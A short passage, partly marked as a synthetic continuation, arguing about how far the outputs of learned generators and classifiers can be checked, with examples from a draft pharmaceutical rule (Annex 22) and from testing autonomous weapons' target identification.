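When a proof checker verifies the model's output, the causes of the model's errors matter much less. Unforeseen failures are possible when a system is learned from data and its output is only weakly checked. That possibility is a reason to ask for more evidence about the classifier, even though it always gives the same answer for the same input.

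None of these arguments justifies excluding the checked generator, although draft Annex 22 would exclude it from critical work in a drug factory. For an unchecked generator, a single standard may have the same result as a ban. Suppose a weapon has to act before anyone can check its target, and nobody can test it in 30,000 representative battles. Its developers then can't show by testing that it misidentifies a target less than once in 10,000 uses, whether it relies on a generator or a deterministic classifier.
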